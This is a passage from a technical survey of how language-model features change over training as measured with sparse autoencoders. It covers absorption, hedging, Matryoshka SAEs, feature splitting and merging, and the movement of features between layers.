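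A more direct test would run the chain on copies of a single checkpoint. The model's features would then be fixed, so any drift would have to come from the SAE. Stecher and colleagues avoided inheritance by training each dictionary from a fresh start, and they also found that early directions had close to chance similarity with the final ones. Fresh starts add differences of their own, so the two designs tend to err in opposite directions. Both showed directions turning a great deal early in training, which is the part of the result most likely to be true of the model.

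### Crowding, fading and misreading

A turned feature may still work well, or it may have become harder to use. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a way to tell these apart. They study continual learning, in which a network trains on one task after another and often loses its skill at the earlier ones. They explain the loss through changes to feature vectors, where a vector's length is the strength with which the model represents the feature. A feature can rotate or change in length, and either can reduce its allocated capacity:

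$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. If a feature is at right angles to all the others, C is 1. When the plural and French features turned together, both kept a capacity of 1. When only the plural feature moved, to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with French became 0.8, and both capacities fell to 1/(1 + 0.64) = 0.61. The paper calls this kind of crowding "overlap". If the plural vector then shrinks to half its length, which the paper calls "fading", its capacity drops to 0.28 and the French feature's capacity rises to 0.86.

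The third problem is misalignment, in which the feature keeps its capacity but the weights that read it point the wrong way. Masip and colleagues argue that retraining those weights can repair misalignment, but that no later layer can recover lost capacity. The second claim is too strong for two features in two dimensions. A read vector of (1.67, 0) gives about 1 for the plural vector (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for the French vector (0, 1), although its greater length also amplifies noise. The claim holds when there are more features than dimensions, because no set of read vectors can then separate them all.

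They then work out how gradient descent moves the vectors in a simple model, in which one vector w reads a weighted sum of features and produces a prediction ŷ for a target y. In simplified form, the average change in feature i is

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)\, f_i\big]\; w$$

where f is the feature's activation and 𝔼 is the average over the new task's data. A feature that is never active in the new task doesn't move at all. One that is active moves along w, towards it or away from it, even if it is useless for the task and merely happened to be present while the model was making errors. Weight decay then removes the protection of inactive features, because their vectors shrink with no gradient to restore them.

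In experiments with five synthetic tasks, forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but only some were relevant to each. Adding read vectors made forgetting worse because they could then pull a feature in more directions. Adding layers also made it worse, and caused some forgetting even when the tasks used separate features.

The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so the researchers trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn and estimated its features with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained jointly on several versions of a model. For the five most important features of each task, the angles stayed fairly stable while the lengths fell. The researchers then rebuilt each task's classifier from the features' new directions, which should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the whole problem. Accuracy returned for the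 first task, which shares features with the second, but barely improved for the others. They concluded that fading, the loss of length, was the main cause, but the experiment is small and the crosscoder's features are estimates. A variant without separate classifiers for each task showed more overlap.

Ordinary pretraining is less harsh than this because it mixes its data, so most features stay in use and the weights that read them keep receiving corrections. Features should therefore change direction but remain readable, which fits what Xu and colleagues saw. An abrupt change of data, as in fine-tuning, is closer to the conditions that Masip and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning can also change which inputs activate a feature.

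### When the readout turns

At the end of the model, the reading weights are the unembedding matrix, or readout, and every checkpoint contains it, so researchers can study its changes without an SAE. For an activation vector h and a token's vector w, the change in the logit between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

He and colleagues isolated the middle term by keeping h fixed and swapping the readout for one from another checkpoint. They dated the readout's early reorganisation in Pythia by combining six measures of change, including how far directions rotate. It happens at around the same time as the turn seen with joint dictionaries in Pythia's activations, near step 1,000. By step 1,000 in the smallest of their three Pythia models, a simple classifier could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns,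 from the token vectors alone. OLMo-2-7B changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of its training, but that peak was not clearly above chance.

One of the swaps tests whether the whole space rotates. He and colleagues took the activations of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 for 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from the same step ranked "are" and "is" correctly for 80 per cent of the prompts, and the final readout did so for 92.5 per cent. When they used Procrustes alignment to rotate the final readout as close as possible to the early one, its accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, not far above chance (50 per cent).

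If the last layer had mostly undergone one shared rotation between those steps, the unaligned readout should have done badly and the alignment should have helped. The opposite happened, so at least for this distinction, the early activations already lay along the direction that the final readout uses. This evidence is narrow because the results on all 320 prompts depend on a single difference vector, "are" minus "is". The alignment was fitted to about 50,000 token vectors at once, and a rotation that is best on average can still be wrong for one pair of tokens.

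Swapping readouts between checkpoints also shows that the readout lags behind the activations. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to step-256 activations gave a next-token loss 1.50 nats lower than applying the step-256 readout. In a check on a smaller part of the text, later readouts kept their advantage after alignment. Most of the 1.50 nats comes from languages in non-Latin scripts, which were rare in Pythia's training data. For English alone, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats.

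The lag is clearer for grammar. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a classifier trained on the last activation vector correctly identified whether the subject of such prompts was singular or plural in more than 90 per cent of cases. The model's own choice between "are" and "is" was at chance, as was the best choice from any other intermediate readout. The activations encoded the subject's number along a direction that the difference between the two tokens' vectors did not yet match. This is misalignment in the sense of Masip and colleagues, except that the readout had not yet lined up with the feature at any point in training.

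He and colleagues also tested whether the optimiser sets this timing. They trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. The typical readout feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The readout with the highest rate ended with token vectors about twice as long as the one with the lowest, and the gains in the final normalisation differed in the opposite direction, as the scaling symmetry allows. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once, and the readout makes up a much larger share of these models than of Pythia-1B, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

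## How features split, merge and absorb one another

If only a feature's direction changes between checkpoints, it still has one counterpart at the later checkpoint. Splitting and merging break this one-to-one match. Suppose a dictionary for step 1,000 has one latent for plural nouns, while a dictionary for step 143,000 has one for plural animals, one for plural tools and several more. The later latents can look the same whether the model has learned to tell these groups apart or still represents plurals exactly as before, with the second dictionary dividing one feature among several latents.

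### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how a simple network comes to divide broad categories into narrower ones. It studies a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity between them. Each input represents an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's properties. A single matrix could compute the same function but would learn it in a different order.

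One of their examples has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. The singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items with a contrast between properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. The relative values of s are √7 (2.65) for the mode that captures what all the items share, √3 (1.73) for the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 each for the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose.

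If a is the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far, then

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where τ is a time constant that is larger when the learning rate is lower. The factor a comes from having two layers. A mode passes through one weight in each layer, a is the product of the two, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both are small, both grow slowly. The mode therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast rise and a levelling off at s. Starting from a small strength ε, it comes within ε of its final value after about

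$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

With ε at 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final strength in 2.1τ, and a mode of strength 1 does so in 6.9τ. The ratio of these times is 3.3, and it approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. With only one weight matrix, the factor a is missing, and every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time.

This explains why networks learn broad distinctions first in hierarchical data. Saxe and colleagues generated such data by passing properties down a branching tree with occasional random changes, and showed that broader distinctions have larger singular values. A broad distinction involves more items and more shared properties, so learning it removes more of the error.

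The example also shows how a split changes the network's hidden vectors and outputs. Suppose the network has learned what all the items share and the contrast between animals and plants, but not yet the contrast between canary and salmon. The two animals then have identical hidden vectors, and the network's score for "can fly" is 0.5 for both. When it learns the last contrast, the canary's score rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall for the salmon in their simulations. Someone who looked only at the salmon's score might think the network had learned something and then forgotten it, even though none of its modes shrank.

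In this theory, a split adds a direction and leaves the old one in place. After the hidden layer has separated canaries from salmon, it still contains the contrast between animals and plants at full strength.

Splits can also be abrupt. A mode with a final strength of 1 that starts at 0.001 takes about 2.4τ to reach 0.1, then 2.2τ to go from 0.1 to 0.9. If it starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8τ to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2τ. A distinction could therefore look absent at several checkpoints in a row and be nearly complete at the next.

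Some distinctions never appear. Saxe and colleagues found that a network can learn a category hidden in noisy data only above a threshold, which depends on the category's size and how clearly its properties stand out. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 properties, but not one of 30 items that share 30.

### How far the theory carries to language models

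A language model meets few of the theory's conditions. The equations assume a linear network, a squared error, a low learning rate, small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Language models have nonlinearities, usually train with Adam, and see some words thousands of times as often as others. There is some evidence that nonlinear networks learn in the same order. Saxe and colleagues compare their result with an earlier simulation of a small nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. They state that their solutions don't apply to a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins, so the solutions can't be used for fine-tuning.

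In the theory, a network learns distinctions in order of strength, measured by their singular values, and broader distinctions are only sometimes stronger. Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which the middle or lowest level has the largest singular values because the categories at that level differ sharply from one another, so the network should learn that level first. In text, a common word may account for more of the next-token loss than a broad category that rarely matters.

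Xu and colleagues found latents for single tokens near the start of Pythia's training and latents for broader concepts later, so features in language models don't simply develop from broad to narrow. One possible reason is that a token's embedding already identifies it, so the model needs to learn very little before a dictionary can find a latent for that token. I expect the theory's broad-to-narrow order to hold better for distinctions that the model has to work out from context. The safest conclusions to carry over from the theory are that distinctions that explain more of the training data tend to appear earlier, and that a later refinement need not remove the feature it refines.

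### When two languages come to share features

Merging is harder to document. The most direct evidence comes from *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), which studies a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, including 950 billion of English and 592 billion of Japanese. The paper trains a new SAE on layer 12 of 24 at each of six checkpoints (steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240), using equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 32 can be active at once.

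They then collected up to 50 texts that activated each latent most strongly. They classed a latent as English or Japanese if those texts were at least 90 per cent in that language, and as mixed otherwise. At the early checkpoints most latents were mixed because they responded to scattered tokens with no clear meaning. By the middle of training more latents belonged to one language. At step 10,000, for example, one latent responded to the English word "known" and another to the Japanese word for "equipment". Towards the end the mixed share rose again, but these latents made sense in both languages. One in the final dictionary responded to passages that define a term in either language.

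Each checkpoint is about ten times further into training than the last, so they show only that the change to shared latents happened sometime after step 10,000. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues extended the work to other layers and model sizes. They found that the two languages aligned gradually, particularly in the middle layers, and that the tendency was stronger in larger models.

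Inaba and colleagues also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Latents for single tokens became more common until the middle of training, and after that latents for concepts did. This agrees with the order Xu and colleagues saw in Pythia. However, the finding is not independent of the language result, because a latent that responds to "cat" in both languages counts as a concept in one analysis and as mixed in the other.

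The researchers compared the make-up of six separate dictionaries, but did not check whether a particular English latent and a particular Japanese latent had merged. The model might have kept both features and added a shared one, and the later dictionary might have used its limited latents to represent the shared one. The 90 per cent rule can also exaggerate the change. A latent that responds to "cat" in both languages, but slightly more strongly in English, could have 50 English texts at the top of its list and so be classed as English.

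Features in a model can also merge partially. Suppose the English and Japanese features for "cat" start at right angles, and each later becomes 0.8 of a shared direction plus 0.6 of its own direction. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.64. A dictionary might represent this with two latents, one shared latent, or a shared latent and two small corrections, depending on its size and how strongly its training favours sparsity. A gradual change in the model could therefore appear as a sudden merger in the dictionary.

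### Splitting in the dictionary

A larger dictionary can split a feature even when the model hasn't changed. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for punctuation marks. A larger dictionary may replace it with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. Each new latent's decoder direction includes the general punctuation direction. The paper also cites earlier work by Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented anything new. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary's latents, but more sparsely.

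Chanin and colleagues found such a split in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary had one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l, instead of a single latent for both. To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. Sparser dictionaries had more splits. Such a split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the letter.

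Dictionaries can also combine features that are separate in the model. If "red" and "triangle" features sometimes occur together, a dictionary with spare latents may learn a single latent for "red triangle", because activating one latent is sparser than activating two. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition.

Researchers who compare checkpoints can use the same dictionary size throughout, so that differences in size don't make features seem to split or merge. But the number of features in the model may change as it trains. A dictionary of 32,768 latents might have more than it needs at step 1,000 and split the few features there finely, then have too few latents for the features at the final checkpoint. Latents that represented parts of one feature would then seem to merge over time. Dictionaries trained from different random starts can also differ, even on the same checkpoint.

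### Why a general latent falls silent

Absorption is a more troublesome kind of split that results from the sparsity penalty. For example, suppose a general feature, "starts with S", has unit direction g, and a specific feature, the word "short", has unit direction s at right angles to g. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation vector is g on most words that start with S, and g + s on "short".

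A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs g + s with two activations of 1, at an L1 cost of 2. Now give the second latent the combined decoder direction instead, scaled to unit length:

$$d = \frac{g + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\,d = g + s$$

A single activation of √2, about 1.41, now reconstructs "short" perfectly, so the first latent can be zero there. It is still active on every other word that starts with S. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so training favours the arrangement with the lower sparsity penalty, in which the first latent is inactive on "short".

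The encoder can easily produce this gap. If the general latent's encoder direction is g − s, its activation is 1 on an ordinary S word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly g, so someone who checked only that direction, or only the passages where the latent is most active, would think it was a perfectly good "starts with S" latent.

Chanin and colleagues proved that training can reach this state by small steps. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The general latent reads with g − δs, and the specific latent's decoder direction is proportional to s + δg. With decoder directions of unit length, the cost on "short" is

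$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so nothing in the loss stands in the way. Their own version of the proof lets the combined decoder direction keep its full length of 1.41, and the cost then falls all the way to 1.

An experiment on a toy dictionary with four latents for four features confirmed the mechanism. The dictionary recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two.

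Dictionaries that limit the number of active latents have no L1 term, but the incentive is much the same, because using one latent for "short" instead of two lets another latent be active. This matters for the checkpoint studies because both Stecher and colleagues and Inaba and colleagues used dictionaries of this type.

Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly in the toy experiment, the specific latent could no longer match it exactly, and the general latent supplied a correction. With both features present, the general latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9, and 0 at strength 0.75. Without the specific feature, it was 1. Weaker absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95 per cent of the time. Many features in language should co-occur often enough for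 this, such as "dog" with "animal" and "Paris" with "city".

### Measuring absorption with first letters

A token's first letter makes a good test for absorption because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the model's activations to check whether they contained that information. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if ablating one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and that latent's direction had at least a slight cosine similarity with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

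The "starts with S" latent that missed "short" had an F1 score of 0.81, which would normally count as a good match with its label. None of the dictionaries tested equalled the probes. Letter latents in sparser dictionaries tended to be usually right when active but miss many words, while those in the least sparse dictionaries caught more words but had more false positives. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for two other models, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

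The absorption rate probably understates the extent of absorption, since it doesn't count partial absorption or absorption shared among several latents. It also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

Bussmann and colleagues observed the effect of dictionary size in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents for the same model, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

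### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, and a stronger sparsity penalty often doesn't help.

Suppose the same two features, the general feature g and the specific feature s, have only one latent between them. Let g occur alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with s on 10 per cent, the probabilities used in one experiment. If the latent points along g, it misses s, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it turns 17 degrees towards s, it reconstructs the input slightly less well when g occurs alone but better when both features are present. The average error falls to 0.07, the lowest a single direction can reach, but the latent no longer represents either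 feature exactly.

This could produce false drift between checkpoints. Suppose the general feature stays fixed while the model gradually learns the specific one. When the specific feature has zero strength, the best direction for the latent is g. At half strength, the best direction is about 7 degrees from g, and at full strength it is 17 degrees from g. A researcher would see the latent turn steadily even though the general feature stayed fixed.

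To measure hedging in real models, they trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to each, and continued for another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that one of the new latents now represents, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. They measured how far the old directions had changed along the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with size but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

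Changing the size therefore trades one fault for the other. Hedging alters both the encoder and the decoder of a latent, while absorption alters the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction intact, which can help identify which of the two has occurred.

### How far Matryoshka SAEs help

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. It is named after the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest:

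$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going unused. For Gemma-2-2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In the "short" example, suppose that the general latent is among the first 2,048 and the specific one is not. If the general latent is active on "short", the smallest reconstruction misses only s, and its squared error is 1. If the general latent is inactive, the reconstruction also misses g, and the error is 2. The gap in the general latent's activity therefore increases reconstruction error, which it did not do in an ordinary dictionary. The protection is weaker when both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes either both or neither.

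With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of comparable design. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance, 70 per cent compared with 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

These gains are large, but all of them were measured on finished models, and the absorption figures come from the first-letter task. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, also points out that the innermost group of the nested design hedges more because it is in effect a narrow dictionary. Changing how much each group counts in the loss improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats the design as a strong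 starting point that needs further correction.

### A silent latent between checkpoints

Absorption can appear partway through training even when every checkpoint uses the same kind of dictionary. Suppose a model represents plural nouns by step 1,000 and develops a separate feature for "dogs" only later. The theory of deep linear networks predicts this order whenever the broad distinction is the stronger one. At step 1,000, the plural latent is active on "dogs". Later, the dictionary can learn a "dogs" latent that includes the plural direction, and the plural latent stops activating on that word. The plural latent then appears to have narrowed, although the model has only gained a feature.

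If the same thing happens with "children", "years" and other common plurals, the old latent may be left with only rare words. It may then fall below the matching threshold, and the researcher would record that the plural feature had vanished. Something similar could have happened to the latent that Xu and colleagues tracked, which at first responded to every sense of "firm" and later only to companies, if another latent took over phrases like "hold firm".

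A probe trained separately at each checkpoint can show whether the plural information is still there. The dictionary itself offers a second check. With the probe's direction for plurals as g, one can add up what every latent contributes along it:

$$g \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{dec}) = \sum_i f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

In the two-feature example, when an input has both features, the general latent contributes 0 and the combined latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, the same amount the general latent contributed before. If the total contribution for "dogs" stays the same across checkpoints while the plural latent drops to zero, the plural feature is still in the model's activations and only the way the dictionary represents it has changed.

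## How a feature can move between layers

When a feature disappears from one layer's dictionary, the model may simply have started computing it in another layer. This is hard to check because a feature doesn't belong to a single layer. Because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs, the reading along a feature's direction d after layer L is a running total of what the token's initial vector h₀ and each layer's output oₖ contribute:

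$$d \cdot h_L = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} d \cdot o_k$$

A model has to work out some features from context, such as one that marks the subject as plural at the last word of "The keys to the cabinet". If layer 4 adds 1 along this feature's direction and no other layer writes along it, the reading is 1 after layer 4 and every later layer. If layer 9 also adds −1, the reading returns to zero, and the feature is readable only after layers 4 to 8.

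An input token's identity can stay readable through most of a model's layers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decoded the activations at each layer of Gemma-2-2B into tokens. On average over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the activations decoded to the input token until around layer 17 of 26, and to the predicted token after that.

A feature moves between layers when training changes the layer that first computes it or the layers where it matters to the output. Researchers can look for the first kind of movement by reading the feature at every depth, and for the second by ablating it at each one. The two don't have to change together. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training changed how a model used information about a text's authorship but left that information in place. Probes that detected authorship from the base model's activations worked nearly as well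 on the post-trained model at every depth, when applied at the positions of the text itself. But when the researchers swapped activations between the two versions, the change in the model's answers came largely from positions after the text, from the middle layers onwards.

### A feature that moves from layer 6 to layer 4

Suppose layer 6 computes the plural-subject feature at step 1,000, and layer 4 computes it at step 143,000. For simplicity, assume the feature's direction stays the same.

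| Along the plural-subject direction | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by layer 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Written by layer 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading after layer 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading after layer 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading after layer 6 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who trains SAEs on the residual stream after layer 6 finds the feature at both checkpoints and concludes that nothing happened to it. A researcher who studies only the stream after layer 4 concludes that the feature emerged after step 1,000, although the model already had it at that step. Removing layer 6's output would hurt subject-verb agreement at step 1,000 but not at step 143,000, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the model had stopped using the feature. If the feature had moved from layer 4 to layer 6 instead, the researcher studying layer 4 would report that it had vanished.

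The move also lets layers 5 and 6 use the feature at step 143,000, whereas only layer 7 and later layers can use it at step 1,000. The readings after layer 6 can't show this change.

Many checkpoint studies look at only one depth. Xu and colleagues' main series follows layer 4, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which trains a crosscoder on several checkpoints, uses activations from the middle of the model. In such a study, the feature was readable at that depth by the reported emergence date. The model may have computed it earlier in training, but in a later layer.

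A feature can also move gradually. If layer 4 writes 0.4 of the feature and layer 6 writes 0.6, the average depth, weighted by contribution, is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2. This average can show a partial move, but it is 5 both for a feature written equally by layers 4 and 6 and for one written entirely by layer 5.

### Matching latents between layers with SAE Match

To follow a feature from layer to layer, researchers need to know which latent in one layer's SAE corresponds to which latent in the next layer's. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which compares only the weights of the two SAEs, without using any text. This is possible because all layers write to the same residual stream, so an unchanged feature can keep its direction across layers.

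Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold θ. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it stay unchanged. Activations tend to grow with depth as the residual stream's vectors get longer, and the thresholds grow with them. The decoder directions have similar lengths at every layer, so they don't reflect this growth.

The first step of the method, parameter folding, moves the threshold θ into the weights. It divides a latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiplies its decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. For example, if θ is 2 and the encoder gives 3, the latent originally adds 3 times its decoder direction. After folding, the encoder gives 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the decoder direction is twice as long. The latent still adds 3 times the original direction, so the SAE's output is the same.

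The second step gives every possible pair of latents a cost, based on the squared differences between their folded weights. For decoder directions u and v of length one, with thresholds θ and φ, the decoder part of the cost is

$$\|\theta u - \varphi v\|^2 = \theta^2 + \varphi^2 - 2\,\theta\varphi\,\cos(u, v)$$

Without folding, both lengths are 1 and the cost is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the candidate with the higher cosine always has the lower cost. Folding can change which candidate is chosen. For example, a latent with threshold 1 might have two candidate partners, the first with a cosine of 0.95 and a threshold of 3, and the second with a cosine of 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2. Their costs are 0.10 and 0.20 without folding, so the first is chosen, but 4.30 and 0.28 with folding, so the second is chosen. The method therefore assumes that a feature's typical strength, relative to other features,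 changes little from one layer to the next.

The last step is to find the one-to-one pairing of all the latents, called a permutation, that has the lowest total cost. This is an assignment problem, for which standard solvers exist. Balagansky and colleagues included both encoder and decoder weights in the cost. Using only the decoder weights worked about as well, while using only the encoder weights did poorly.

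### Results on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on the finished Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer. Another language model judged whether the written descriptions of matched latents had the same meaning. Folding improved these ratings, and pairs with a low matching error tended to have similar descriptions. Similarity declined gradually with distance from the starting layers (10, 12 and 20) but remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the pairings between neighbouring layers to link layers further apart worked over short distances, but matching the distant layers directly was more reliable.

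They then used the matches to skip a layer by encoding the activations before it, reordering the latents according to the pairing, and decoding them with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction loss only a little. However, passing the earlier layer's reconstruction straight on without reordering did at least as well. Part of the success therefore comes from the similarity between neighbouring layers' activations, and the result is weak evidence that each individual pair is right.

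In the early layers, almost no matched latents had the same description, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity. The average number of active latents per token varies between 59 and 141 in the first five layers, and choosing dictionaries with more even averages improved the results. But from layer 5 to layer 10 the averages range only from 68 to 77, so uneven sparsity can't fully explain the poor matches there. The paper also suggests that early latents may be more polysemantic and harder to describe. The early layers may also transform features more.

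One-to-one matching also fails when a latent splits from one layer to the next, because only one of the narrower latents can be its partner and the others must be paired with other latents. The method also assigns a partner to a new feature, though high dissimilarity between the two can show that the match is poor.

In principle, SAE Match could help detect features moving between layers during training. A researcher could run it at each checkpoint and record the layer where each chain of matches begins. A chain might miss an earlier layer only because that layer's dictionary represented the feature differently, so the researcher would have to check the starting layer separately with probes. They would also have to connect chains from different checkpoints, and decoder directions alone are a poor guide for this because they rotate during training.

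### Time and depth in *The Birth of Knowledge*

There is little direct evidence of individual features moving between layers during training. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied training time and depth in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, but varied them one at a time. They took the activation at the last token of each exam question and encoded it with dictionaries of 512 latents, only one of which could be active per question.

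For the time analysis, they applied a dictionary from the final checkpoint to 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3 per cent of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the end. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Since the dictionary contains only directions from the final checkpoint, a feature that had a different direction earlier in training could look absent. A temporary change in the activations could also explain the fall and recovery, without any loss of features.

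To study depth, the researchers trained dictionaries on selected layers and applied them to the others. Latents from the earliest layers were active in those layers, almost inactive in the middle of the model, and partly active again near the end. The researchers concluded that early features re-emerge in later layers. But only one latent was active per question, so a feature could be present and go uncounted because another latent had a stronger activation. The analysis also doesn't compare depth profiles from different checkpoints, so it can't show that any feature moved during training.

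### Information that changes depth

A better measurement of movement comes from Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*. They probed BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at 58 points over 2 million training steps and with five random seeds. The probes covered nine tasks, including parts of speech, topic and sentiment. Each probe learned a weight α for every layer, and the weights give a centre of gravity:

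$$\text{centre} = \sum_k k\,\alpha_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres for all nine tasks were in the lower half of the model. They rose until about step 10,000 and then gradually separated. Topic moved towards the lower layers, sentiment and inference between sentences moved higher, and syntax settled near the middle. The centres varied little between seeds, even though the probes' directions differed greatly, so depth may be more consistent between runs than direction.

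But each task depends on many features, so its centre can move even if every feature stays in the same layer. If a probe gives equal weight to one feature in layer 2 and another in layer 10, the centre is 6. If the second feature becomes more useful and its weight rises to 0.75, the centre moves to 8. This could explain some of the rise for sentiment and inference, because the probes for both tasks also improved late in training. The model may have added new features in higher layers without moving the old ones.

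The result also depends on the probing method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that different methods can give very different centres of gravity, and even change the order in which tasks appear through the layers. Using the same method at every checkpoint avoids the most obvious error, but changes in the activations may still shift the centre of gravity even when the feature's depth has not changed.

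An earlier study, *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020), found that a probe's performance on semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked around step 150,000 of ALBERT's training and then declined slightly. It suggested that some of the information in particular layers was dwindling. That information could have moved to another layer, or the model could have lost it. In Pythia, *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that the earliest layers settled quickly and the middle layers changed most. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to look for movement, but the study's measures describe whole layers rather than individual features.

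### Attention heads that trade roles

The clearest example of a function moving between layers involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. One head in layer 5 was the main "successor" head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while a head in layer 11 gained more of it.

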